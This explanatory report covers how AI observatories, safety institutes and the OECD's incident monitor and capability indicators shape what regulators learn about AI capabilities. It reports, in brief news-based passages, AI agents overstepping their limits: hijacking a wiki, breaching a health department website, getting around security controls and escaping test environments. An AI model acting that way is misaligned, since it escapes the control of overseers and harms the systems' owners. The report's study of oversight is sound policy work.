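# How AI observatories and safety institutes shape what regulators notice about AI capabilities

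## What it means to monitor AI capabilities, and who does it

AI monitoring is the regular collection of information about artificial intelligence for policymakers. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) distinguishes it from measurement. A measurement is any information that reduces uncertainty, such as a single test of how well a model writes software. Monitoring means repeating the measurement to detect changes.

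Governments need monitoring because a regulator can act only on a change that somebody has recorded and passed on. A law may allow an official to restrict a model that can break into computer networks without human help, but the official can't apply it without knowing that such a model exists. Private companies hold much of the evidence at first. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) points out that when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, the make-up of its training data and the computing power behind it, citing competition and safety. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, called what governments lack "regulatory visibility": they have to know where and how AI is being developed, and be able to ask about it, before they can oversee it.

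### Four things that people call monitoring

Officials use the phrase "monitoring AI" for at least four activities, and the results of one can be a poor guide to the others.

The monitoring activity most directly related to risk is finding out models' capabilities, meaning what they can do when somebody tests or uses them. For instance, Britain's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of two recent open-weight models (models that anyone can download), GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. They performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government can use results like this to estimate how long it has between the first closed model with a given skill and an open-weight model with the same skill, which nobody can recall once it is released.

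Other monitors count harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which AI led to harm, and an AI hazard as one in which it plausibly could have. Harm appears after capability, sometimes long after, because somebody first has to misuse the new skill or suffer from it. Harm can also rise while capability stays the same, because more people are using the same models.

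Uptake is how widely firms, public services and people use AI, and surveys are the usual way to measure it. Uptake matters a great deal for jobs and productivity, but these surveys provide little information about the newest models, which may be available only to a few dozen testers when their capabilities are most surprising.

Finally, many governments want to know how strong their country's AI sector is. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) describes Stanford University's index for comparing countries, which draws on journal articles, patents, private investment, hiring, supercomputers, new AI laws and internet speed. The index also counts notable machine learning models, but the count doesn't show whether the latest model sorts photographs or finds flaws in banking software. Some observatories also call this national capacity "capability", which makes it easy to confuse with what the models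 themselves can do.

A recent case shows why it helps to keep the four apart. On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined. This is a count of harm, and it could have jumped because models became more capable, because more criminals were using the models they already had, or because victims had become more willing to report attacks. Tests of the models would help to distinguish between these explanations, which the count alone cannot do.

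### Observatories, institutes and regulators

An AI observatory is a public body or programme that compiles existing data on AI for policymakers, including news, surveys, investment figures, publications and expert ratings. The OECD launched its AI Policy Observatory in 2020 to help governments put shared AI principles into practice, and it provides data on AI trends and a large database of national policies. Other observatories cover one region or country. *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the European Commission's AI Watch, which tracks AI development, adoption and impact across Europe, and a Brazilian observatory that opened in 2024.

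An AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced AI models or develops such tests. Britain founded the first in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its entry in the OECD's policy database, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), lists the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore among the countries that followed. The entry is typical of what an observatory holds, in that it records that the institute tests models before and after release but doesn't give the results. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found that the British, American and Japanese institutes are all technical bodies inside government whose main work is testing models. Each has a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI but no general responsibility for AI in its country.

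Britain's AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before their release, but it has no authority over anybody. Its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), describes it as "not a regulator", gives it no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and says its tests will not certify any system as safe. The institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

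A regulator has legal power over AI developers or users. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the main example for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. According to the Commission, the Office has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand information and access to a model, and to fine a developer that breaks the rules. Most observatories and institutes have none of these powers and can only inform a body that does.

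### What decides whether a body notices a change

What such a body can notice depends largely on design choices about its data sources, mandate, and reporting schedule.

How early a change in AI capabilities can be detected depends on the data source. Counts of news stories or research papers include a capability only after someone has written about it, while a tester with access to an unreleased model can find it earlier. But testers find only what they test for, and newspapers sometimes report kinds of harm that nobody had thought to test for.

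A monitoring body's mandate sets what it looks at and what it may demand. An observatory told to track investment and skills may do that job perfectly and never record that models have learned to hack. The British institute began with voluntary information-sharing, so it depended on the goodwill of the companies it examined. In the EU, by contrast, a developer has a legal duty to tell the Commission once it learns that a model it is building will count among the most advanced.

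If changes come evenly through the year, reporting them yearly adds an average delay of six months, and almost twelve at worst, on top of the time it takes to compile the report. Monitoring can also seem more current than it is. *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* says AI Watch has a "Live Data" section that uses real-time data, but the Ada Lovelace Institute had found in 2023 that AI Watch's dashboards did not run on live data.

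### Detected, passed on, published

Noticing a change in AI capabilities involves three separate stages: detecting it, which means recording evidence of it; passing that evidence to someone with the power to act; and publishing it. An observatory often does the last two at once, because it reaches ministries through its publications. A safety institute can brief a minister privately and publish later, or never.

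The British institute gave an unusually visible example in late 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) records that the government had moved it that July into the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. He read parts of the letter to the committee the next day, according to the transcript in the MP Liam Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The institute wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. Though "highly uncertain", it believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods. The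 government put the letter online that afternoon, about a day after the institute had passed on its warning. Detection had come earlier, when the institute's researchers first recorded the evidence behind the warning.

Monitoring does not always go smoothly. In a hypothetical case, a developer starts selling a model in January and updates it in March. The product keeps its name, but the new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) can find and exploit, without human guidance, flaws in the software that runs water pumps.

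- *Detection fails* if the national institute tested the January version and sees no reason to test again. Nobody has attacked a waterworks, so there is no news story for an observatory to count either.
- *Passing on fails* if a tester at the institute does find the new skill and reports it to the ministry for technology, where it stays. The water regulator, which could order the utilities to repair their software, never hears of it.
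- *Publication fails* if the water regulator gets the report and acts on it, but the finding remains confidential. The country's own pumps are now safer. Utilities abroad run the same software and know nothing, and no observatory can enter the change in its records.

Secrecy at the last stage may be the right decision, since attackers could also learn from a public report. But it still disadvantages people who had no part in that decision.

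### Where the idea came from

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic proposed that governments monitor AI as routinely as they track inflation and road traffic. They argued that AI kept taking governments by surprise. Facial recognition and deepfakes had spread before officials looked at them, though both had spent years in open research. Governments usually responded by convening experts, which Whittlestone and Clark considered too slow and too irregular.

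Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments monitor both AI systems already in use and the development of new capabilities. Governments could test systems in use for bias, robustness and potential for misuse, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had done in 2019, when it tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that many worked less well for some groups than others. They could follow new capabilities through research papers, scores on standard tests, and inputs such as data and computing power. A sharp rise in the computing power used for one kind of system might give warning before any test score did. Whittlestone and Clark also suggested focusing on particular domains, such as software that attacks or defends other software on its own. If offensive uses were advancing faster than defensive ones, a government could put money into defence.

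Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments do the core of this work themselves, setting the questions, owning the data and tools, and contracting out some of the research. They reasoned that in-house work was more likely to fit the decisions ministers faced and would train officials to understand the technology. They hoped monitoring would provide early warning, check whether products obeyed the law, reward fairer systems through public rankings, help direct research funding, and allow comparisons between countries. Their suggested pilot projects covered all four kinds of monitoring and included a national record of harms and a study of the country's competitiveness.

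Whittlestone and Clark's proposal had a limit that looks striking now. In a footnote, they wrote that governments would generally examine only systems already on sale and would not seek more information than an ordinary customer could get, though they allowed for some confidential exchange with industry about security threats. They also foresaw that a government might set up a "measurement body" with poor connections to the officials who make decisions, so that it detected changes but failed to pass them on.

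Two years later the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research institute, adopted their definitions and concluded that the UK government lacked the tools to follow AI at all. It surveyed the existing monitors and found them useful but incomplete.

| Monitor | Run by | Data | Schedule | Weakness, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report | Venture capital investors | The authors' choice of notable developments | Yearly | Dates quickly; may reflect investors' concerns |
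| AI Index | Stanford University | Existing datasets, test scores from papers, searches of parliamentary records | Yearly | Dates quickly |
| Epoch's database of models | Non-profit | Public details of over 500 models, with estimates where details are missing | Live | Misses unreleased and undocumented models |
| AI Incident Database | Non-profit | News reports that users submit | As reports arrive | Leans towards high-profile failures |
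| Metaculus | Public benefit corporation | Forecasts by its users | Continuous | Few forecasts on some questions |
| AI Watch | European Commission | Dashboards, case studies, an index | Index yearly, the rest irregular | Mostly covers Europe |

Only AI Watch was a public body's own project. The OECD's observatory, which the review discussed separately, was then focused on AI strategies, skills and investment. Governments also could not simply rely on the test scores that companies advertise. Developers did not publish them consistently, and a model can score well because the test questions were in its training data.

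On access, the Ada Lovelace Institute came close to reversing the 2021 proposal. It thought a government could add the information that an ordinary customer cannot get, namely commercially sensitive material that companies might share voluntarily or under legal compulsion. It recommended three pilots, in which the government would keep a public record of harms and failures, including incidents known only to existing regulators; gather figures on the use of computing power; and ask companies to tell it when they planned to train a large new model. The institute warned that the computing figures might become a weaker guide to capability as training grew more efficient. GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, by Nikhil Mulani and Whittlestone, had just set out a voluntary version of the third pilot, under which leading developers would report test results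 and computing needs both before and during a model's deployment. Whittlestone had thus moved some way from relying on what an ordinary customer can see.

Governments have since built several of these parts. Institutes in Britain and elsewhere test models, some of them before release. The OECD counts incidents from news reports, and EU law requires developers to give notice of their most advanced models. These are separate bodies, each with its own data, mandate and schedule, whereas Whittlestone and Clark had imagined a shared infrastructure inside each government.

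## The OECD incident monitor: harms counted from news reports

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is a public database that the OECD compiles automatically from news reports worldwide. The OECD launched it in 2023 as part of its AI observatory, to give policymakers real-time evidence about AI systems that cause harm and to prepare for a common method of reporting incidents across countries. By late November 2026, it held about 19,400 entries. The OECD cannot compel developers to answer questions or hand over models, so the monitor contains only what journalists have published.

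The monitor takes its definitions of an incident (actual harm) and a hazard (plausible harm) from the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024). Both definitions cover harm that results, directly or indirectly, from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Because the definitions include development, a model that learned during training to break into power stations' computers could count as a hazard before anybody had used it. The definitions can therefore cover changes in capability, but the news reports the monitor relies on may not mention them.

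### From news story to entry

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process in use since November 2024, which has five steps:

1. *Gathering the news.* Event Registry, a commercial news service, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". It also tags events with concepts. The monitor takes only events with an AI-related tag, such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition".
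2. *Sorting the events.* GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, reads a summary of each event and filters out those that seem to involve neither an incident nor a hazard. The larger GPT-4o then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. *Voting.* The same models classify each article in the event from its content, and the most common label wins. If they first called an event an incident but then label two of its three articles as hazards, it becomes a hazard. If no article qualifies as either, the event drops out.
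4. *Adding details.* Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in fields such as country, type of harm, severity and people affected. It uses three articles from different outlets, favouring those that rank highly in their own countries.
5. *Grouping similar events.* Software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries most resemble the new one, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, it becomes a new entry.

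The process runs daily on events that are one to four days old, and articles can be added to an event for four days after it first appears. The OECD chose this window to capture the peak of press coverage, and it warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. The model writes the summary only once, when the entry is added. If newspapers correct a story in the second week, the old entry will probably stay the same, and the correction may create a new one.

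The OECD does not verify the news reports, and the models add errors. One entry from November 2026 concerns a warning by the police commissioner of Hyderabad, in India. According to the summary, hackers' use of AI has already led to significant fraud, but the explanation below it classes the event as a hazard because no harm has occurred. Two South Korean entries from the same month date recent events to 2023, probably because the model guessed the year. The description of the method also seems out of date, since it lists three labels while the explanations in recent entries mention five, including "complementary information" and "beneficial use".

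### A scam and a test score

On 10 November 2026 the OECD's AIM recorded a shopping scam in Serbia, in which criminals used deepfakes and AI-generated influencers on TikTok and Instagram to sell products that were fake or didn't exist. Event Registry could group the press articles about it and easily tag them as AI-related. The models labelled the event an incident because consumers had already lost money, and classified it as economic harm, with consumers as the people affected. AIM kept a separate entry for a Turkish scam from the same day, in which fraudsters hacked WhatsApp accounts and used AI to imitate the owners' writing style.

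The Serbian entry doesn't name the AI tools or explain whether they could do anything last year's tools couldn't. A regulator who reads it learns that deepfake fraud is happening, but learns almost nothing about what the tools can do.

Suppose a developer's new model completes 60% of a set of difficult hacking tasks, up from 15% for its predecessor, and the developer tells only a safety institute. A bank regulator would care far more about this result than about another shopping scam. But no newspaper has reported it, so Event Registry has no articles to group, and the result is left out at the first step, before a language model is used to assess whether it is a hazard.

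If a trade magazine did publish the result, the models might well accept it, because they accept much weaker evidence. In late November 2026, *AIM* listed eight entries dated 27 November. Six were hazards, and four of those were warnings or forecasts from an AI safety researcher, the bank JP Morgan, a director of the Bank of Japan and the head of BaFin, Germany's financial regulator. Earlier that month, the monitor had recorded a warning by the governor of the Bank of England that frontier AI increases the risk of cyberattacks. Gains in hacking ability can therefore reach the monitor once somebody important talks about them in public. When that person is a regulator, policymakers who use the monitor are reading what other policymakers already think.

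Actual harm can also stay out of the press for some time. Euronews' *Abtrünnige OpenAI-Agenten kapern deutsches Wiki* (2026) reported that rogue OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had hijacked a German wiki, and that this had stayed secret for weeks. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that companies decide how, when and what to report after such episodes. The monitor's dates don't show this delay because they are based on when news appears. For example, an entry dated 10 November 2026 concerns Australia's plan for an AI regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June.

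### What a rising count can mean

About 1,000 AI events a day go through the monitor's process. The OECD says in one paragraph that these yield "around 10" incidents and hazards a day, and in another that they yield "on average 30". It was already giving both figures in September 2025. The running total is a better guide. *AIM* held about 17,930 entries in late September 2026 and about 19,440 two months later, an increase of roughly 25 a day. Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software, had counted just over 3,200 entries for the first nine months of 2025, or about 12 a day.

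The rate therefore seems to have doubled in about a year, although some of the recent growth may come from older events that the OECD is reprocessing with its current method. To see why such a rise is hard to interpret, it helps to break the count into four factors:

entries = uses of AI × harmful events per use × share that the press reports × entries per reported event

A more capable model can raise the second factor, for instance by making a fraud more convincing. The other three factors can double the count even if models don't change.

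The first factor has grown. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI at 8.7% in 2023 and 20.2% in 2025. If firms' use of AI rose in proportion to that share and nothing else changed, the number of harmful events from that use would have more than doubled.

Journalists' interest changes too, as does the effort that goes into collecting their stories. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, writes that incident reports in the separate AI Incident Database, which relies on submissions from the public, rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. But the database's operators attribute a dip in 2022 to limits in their data collection, not to a real decline in incidents. Reports about ChatGPT, which was new and widely covered, made up a large part of the rebound in 2023.

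The number of entries per event is erratic. On 26 and 27 September 2026 the monitor gained five overlapping entries about OpenAI's agents. Three mention the pause in training that followed, and four mention access or attempted access to government data or websites. One of the five covers tens of thousands of security incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating. Another entry from those two days records a 500-rupee fine given to a man in Bengaluru because a traffic camera mistook the guitar bag on his back for a passenger without a helmet. The monitor has a field for severity, but a plain count of entries doesn't reflect it.

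The OECD tries to correct for press attention by also showing incidents and hazards as a percentage of all AI events in the news. By this measure incidents have declined, even though the OECD's *AI Incidents* describes an "exponential increase" in their number. The percentage is a poor measure of harm because most AI news is about other things, such as products and share prices. If harmful events double while AI news as a whole triples, the percentage falls by a third.

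### Themes and languages

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, published in February 2026, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. Some themes gained share, some lost it, and others rose and fell.

A regulator who wants to know about hacking will find a separate series for cyberattacks more useful than a total that also includes deepfakes and job cuts. But because the themes' shares add up to 100%, a theme's share can fall even as its incidents increase. If all reports double while those about privacy grow by half, privacy's share falls by a quarter. A theme with a falling share may therefore still deserve more of a regulator's time.

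Shares also depend on which newspapers the monitor draws on. On 17 November 2026 the OECD published a comparison of German-language media with global trends, this time across 15 themes. Because the monitor measures coverage and not harm directly, differences between languages can reflect editors' habits as well as real differences in harm between countries. A study of German reporting on AI by the research centre CAIS found that coverage rose and fell with events such as the EU's AI Act, and that an economic view of AI dominated it. Child safety could take up a smaller share of such coverage even if German children were no safer than children elsewhere.

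Incident databases can also miss incidents reported in languages that nobody searched. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 109 incidents added to the AI Incident Database between February and April 2026. Some were recent, but much of the work went into finding older incidents the database had missed, especially in non-English media. The OECD's monitor has an advantage because Event Registry continuously covers the world's press, and the choice of articles takes account of an outlet's standing in its own country. However, the monitor still depends on a local press that writes about AI.

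### Harm to workers

Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, tested how well the monitor serves a policymaker who wants to know what AI is doing to American workers. A search for entries from January 2023 to August 2024 that listed workers among those affected returned 600 incidents, based on 6,744 news reports. The monitor had marked 35% of these incidents as future threats, meaning harms that had not yet happened, compared with 25% of all its entries. Among the worker incidents in arts, entertainment and recreation, 70% were marked as future threats.

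Ledford also found the data awkward to use because the bulk download left out the field for affected people, so Ledford had to search through the website. The AI Incident Database had no such field. Keyword searches there produced 126 candidate incidents, of which only 57 concerned AI's effects on work. Ledford concluded that relying on news risks over-representing some sectors, and that what a tracker records depends on how journalists frame a story.

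These searches predate the current method, but entries from November 2026 have a similar problem. The monitor classed forecasts of job losses by JP Morgan and by the head of Germany's employment agency as hazards, which fits the definition. But it classed SAP's plans as an incident, although the German software company was only considering 10,000 layoffs. A regulator using the monitor to count incidents that affected workers would therefore include layoffs that had not happened.

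### What the press adds

The monitor is nevertheless much faster than most sources available to governments. An entry usually appears within days of a news story, whereas a yearly report might take a year to include the same incident. The monitor also covers countries that have no safety institute and picks up harms that few testers would think to look for, such as candidates using smart glasses to cheat in a Portuguese medical exam.

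The monitor also doesn't need a developer's permission. OpenAI could not keep the September stories about its agents out of the database once newspapers had printed them. Those stories also provided some evidence about capability, because they showed that the agents could get around security controls. In a December 2026 post on the OECD's blog about agents escaping their test environments, Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé linked to an entry in the monitor as evidence. They also pointed out that officials may know that AI can help with certain hacking tasks but be unable to estimate how many more attacks will follow. The monitor can help count those attacks after they happen, if somebody reports them.

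### Plans for direct reports

The OECD has always regarded press reports as a starting point, and it acknowledges that they probably cover a small subset of incidents. According to a summary by NRAT, Ukraine's repository of academic texts, the trends paper treats news stories and court rulings as indirect indicators that give only a partial picture. To fill the gaps, the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) sets out a shared format for describing incidents. The monitor already uses some of the format's fields, including country, industry and affected people. The next stage is to let people submit incidents directly in this format and to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities.

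As of 2 December 2026, the OECD had not yet opened the monitor to submissions or added court rulings as a source. It still described the submission process as "currently being developed" and the rulings as a next step, in the same words as in September 2025. Some court cases do enter the monitor through news reports, such as that of Christopher Woolcott, whom a British court convicted after he used ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid. Developers of the most advanced models send the reports that EU law requires to the EU AI Office rather than the OECD.

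With direct submissions, a tester could enter the unreported hacking result as a hazard without waiting for a newspaper to cover it. But a developer that wanted to keep the result quiet would have no reason to submit it, and a safety institute might have promised confidentiality in return for access. The monitor would then rely on people with the evidence to share it, a problem it avoids by using news reports.

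Somebody would also have to decide which submissions were urgent. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no working criteria for when a country that detects an incident should alert others, and proposed a common set. Until governments adopt something like it, the database could give a serious hazard the same prominence as a minor incident.

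## The OECD capability indicators: expert ratings against human abilities

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators compare AI systems with people on nine scales. Each scale covers one human ability, such as language or vision, and has five levels. The indicators rate capabilities directly, whereas the incident monitor picks up a capability only when journalists write about it. A minister can see from them that AI was rated at level 3 for language and level 2 for problem solving. The OECD published a beta version of the scales in June 2025, in *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*, and invited comments on it.

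The OECD's Centre for Educational Research and Innovation developed the indicators over five years with more than 50 outside experts, mostly computer scientists and psychologists. Of these, 32 wrote the technical chapters and another 25 reviewed them. Germany's labour ministry supports the wider programme. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* (2025) describes the long-term aim as "a PISA for AI". PISA is the OECD's programme of school assessments, which has tested 15-year-olds around the world for 25 years.

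### How the experts reach a rating

Level 1 covers things AI could do long ago, such as finding web pages by keyword. Level 5 requires every aspect of the human ability, and the levels in between describe the main steps. According to the OECD's overview of the ratings, a system must "consistently and reliably" show most of what a level's description contains to earn that level. The OECD's chapter on method is stricter and requires all of it.

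The difference affects at least one result. The experts placed large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, on the border between levels 2 and 3 for language, because these models invented facts, reasoned poorly and could not keep learning once in use. The models received level 3 because they met most of its description, but under the stricter rule they would presumably have received level 2.

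Ideally, every scale would rest on formal tests that both people and AI systems could take, but many abilities have no such tests, so the experts also used competitions, studies of individual systems and their own judgement. The OECD's account of the scales shows that this mix varies considerably. For vision, the experts sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600. They also rated 32 component skills, using the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and the answers of ChatGPT 4o. Half of the applications were at level 2, three reached level 4 and none reached level 5. The experts judged level 3 to be the highest at which performance was robust.

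For metacognition, the ability to judge one's own knowledge and reasoning, the experts estimated how much metacognition each question in three existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) demanded, then compared the models' results with those estimates. Creativity had no comprehensive benchmark, so they relied on examples of what existing systems had produced.

| Scale | Rating, November 2024 | Systems behind the rating |
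|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models such as GPT-4o, just over the threshold |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's AIBO robot |
| Problem solving | 2 | Specialised planning and checking software |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program; language models are typically at 2 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | The most advanced language models |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models and similar generative AI |
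| Vision | 3 | The best computer vision applications |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in tightly controlled factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation |

All the ratings are 2 or 3, which the OECD attributes partly to how it built the scales. The experts put what AI had already achieved at the bottom and what remained difficult at the top, so the middle of each scale is roughly where AI stood in 2024. They also drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the release.

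### Problem solving, level by level

A hospital's staff roster can illustrate how the levels of one scale differ. The example is invented, but it follows the published descriptions.

1. *Fully specified problems.* Somebody gives the system a list of nurses, shifts and rules in precise terms, and it finds a roster that satisfies them.
2. *Problems in a profession's usual terms.* The system combines numbers with reasoning about time, space and change. It can predict how staffing needs would shift as influenza spreads from one ward to the next.
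3. *Problems in everyday language.* A manager explains the trouble in a few ordinary sentences, and the system works out what to calculate. It can also reason about what the people involved believe and intend.
4. *Problems that nobody has stated.* The system notices, from the way staff talk and swap shifts, that one ward is overworked, and it develops an approach. It builds rapport with the staff and learns from earlier cases.
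5. *Problems that cross professions.* A dispute over the roster involves labour law, patient safety and a nurse whom colleagues are bullying. The system helps to settle it while maintaining long-term relationships with everyone concerned. The OECD calls this level aspirational.

For each level, the experts identified five to ten AI benchmarks, along with adaptable human tests and any existing example systems. They awarded level 2 because of symbolic AI, older software that follows explicit rules. It includes delivery planners and model checkers, which verify whether a design can ever enter a forbidden state. These programs are far better than people in their narrow fields.

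The experts judged that language models could understand problems in ordinary language, a level 3 skill, but were brittle, and that the kinds of problems they could solve reliably were closer to level 1. The experts reached the same judgment about the preview of OpenAI's o1, an early "reasoning model" (a model trained to work through a problem step by step before it answers).

Because the published rating describes the best systems of any type, it can hide large changes. If a new language model rose from level 1 to level 2 in the kinds of problems it could solve, the rating for problem solving would still be 2, because planning software had already reached that level. Similarly, the creativity rating is at level 3 because of AlphaZero, a program from 2017 that taught itself board games, so language models could catch up with it without changing the rating. The commentary beside the ratings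 discusses language models separately, but a busy official is most likely to remember the single number.

### Why the OECD preferred human abilities to test scores

The OECD argues against relying on benchmarks mainly because few policymakers can interpret them. *From PISA to AI* gives the example of o1's score of 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and asks whether this means that AI is ready for use throughout the economy. Even AI researchers often don't know how a test score relates to practical work. Lists of work tasks are more concrete, but they are harder to follow than the OECD's nine abilities because a modern economy has tens of thousands of tasks, and each may draw on several abilities at once.

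Another argument for measuring AI against human abilities is that those abilities change slowly. Models can reach the top of a benchmark within a year or two, after which the benchmark no longer shows whether they are improving (saturation). The OECD therefore expects its scales to stay informative until AI surpasses the full range of human performance, and to allow a comparison between, say, 2024 and 2030 that no single benchmark could support.

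This is a good reason to have such scales, but they avoid saturation partly by being coarse. A rating on a five-level scale can stay at 2 for years while models improve greatly within that level. The scales also depend partly on benchmarks, which supply much of the evidence for the lower and middle levels. The OECD notes that a task's level on the language scale may change when researchers make its test harder.

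The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, deals with saturation in another way, by combining many benchmarks into one measure that compares models over time. When models score near the maximum on an old test, newer and harder ones can still distinguish them. Such an index can register a small gain quickly, but a minister who wants to know what the gain means for teachers or nurses will find the OECD's descriptions more useful.

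### What the scales would show of a gain in hacking

The indicators' categories reflect the purpose of the OECD project that produced them. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* describes that purpose as identifying which human capabilities will be too difficult for AI and robots over the next few decades, and what education would allow most people to develop them. Dividing capability into the abilities that people use at work suits that purpose, but it leaves the indicators without a scale for hacking, for knowledge that helps to make weapons, or for doing AI research without human help.

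A defender of the indicators could reply that these skills depend on general abilities. Hacking requires reading code, planning several steps ahead and noticing when an approach is failing, so a model that improved at hacking should also rise on the scales for problem solving, knowledge and metacognition. To test this argument, suppose one model can only point out flaws in code it is shown, while its successor can break into a company's network without help.

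The successor would probably score no higher on the problem-solving scale. Computer networks are formal systems that engineers describe in precise terms, so the attack fits the descriptions of levels 1 and 2, and AI is already at level 2. Level 3 also requires reasoning about people's beliefs and intentions, and level 4 requires building rapport, but neither ability helps much in attacking an unpatched server.

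The OECD distinguishes between AI that does what people do, only faster or more accurately, and AI that does something people can't do at all. It may extend its scales to cover the second kind, but they have no extra level for the first. A model that finds software flaws a thousand times faster than an expert would therefore not be rated higher for its speed, although that speed could overwhelm the people who have to repair the flaws.

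The knowledge scale best supports the counter-argument. Its level 3 already includes computer programming, alongside writing stories and creating illustrations. Level 4 requires AI to learn step by step through interaction and recognise the gaps in its knowledge. A model that explores an unfamiliar network and adapts to what it finds would be some evidence for level 4. But a regulator who looked up the new rating would read that AI could now do household tasks, support the elderly or work on an open factory floor, and would find no reason in the description to call the banks.

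The indicators would show AI's ability to do AI research even later. The knowledge scale gives scientific research as an example of a level 5 task, along with making public policy decisions and arguing legal cases. A model could take over much of the work in an AI laboratory and still be rated below level 5 because it lacked the other abilities in that level's description. The language scale refers to "world knowledge" without distinguishing between subjects, so it would not separate knowledge useful for weapons, such as how to grow a dangerous virus, from knowledge of any other subject.

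The rule that AI must perform "consistently and reliably" can also lead regulators to underestimate the risk of misuse. It suits employers, who need a system that works nearly every time, but an attacker can keep trying. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give it about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). The experts would be right to call this model unreliable, even though an attacker who kept trying would probably succeed with it.

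General scales would therefore register a broad advance in AI, which might include better hacking, but would probably miss a gain confined to hacking. The OECD nevertheless proposes level 5 on every scale as a possible benchmark for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the full range of human abilities. It says that as long as AI falls short of level 5, officials can weigh "AGI-level" risks against evidence instead of conjecture. That may be reasonable for risks that require human-level ability in every area. But breaking into a network doesn't require human-level physical manipulation or social interaction, so low ratings for those abilities don't indicate how large that risk is.

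### Ratings fixed in November 2024

The OECD completed its ratings in November 2024 and published them on 3 June 2025. Some of the evidence was older, since the account of metacognition describes GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as state-of-the-art models. Reasoning models became a common product in the seven months before publication. The experts had considered the preview of OpenAI's o1, but o3 and DeepSeek's R1 came out too late for them to rate. Both models were available when the ratings were published, and the OECD said it would rate them in the next edition.

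It also announced an ambitious programme to keep the indicators current. Most of it has yet to appear in public.

| Promise | Planned date | Published by late November 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| First update of the ratings | Early 2026 | Apparently not |
| Monthly survey of an expert panel | From 2026 | No results apparent |
| Analysis of likely AI breakthroughs | 2026 | Apparently not |
| Workshop on where new tests are needed | 2026 | No record apparent |
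| Development of new tests | 2027 | Not yet due |

Work on the update continued in early 2026, when the team was asking for benchmarks and other evidence. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* lists two priorities for the year: keeping the indicators up to date and linking them to jobs. Only the second seems to have led to a publication. By June, the project's list of publications included a paper on jobs from 26 May but no new ratings. On 8 September, *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (Karamanli, 2026), a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, still described the indicators as "currently published in beta form". The most recent papers in the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability*, up to 17 November, concern computing power, AI agents and media coverage. The OECD may have held its workshop or begun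 its survey privately, but that would not help an official who depends on the published ratings, which are now just over two years old.

The OECD modelled the monthly survey on a University of Chicago panel of economists and intended it to cover abilities that have no public benchmark. The survey would have been especially useful for noticing changes, because a panel could have given its opinion of a new reasoning model within weeks, without waiting for a revision of all nine scales.

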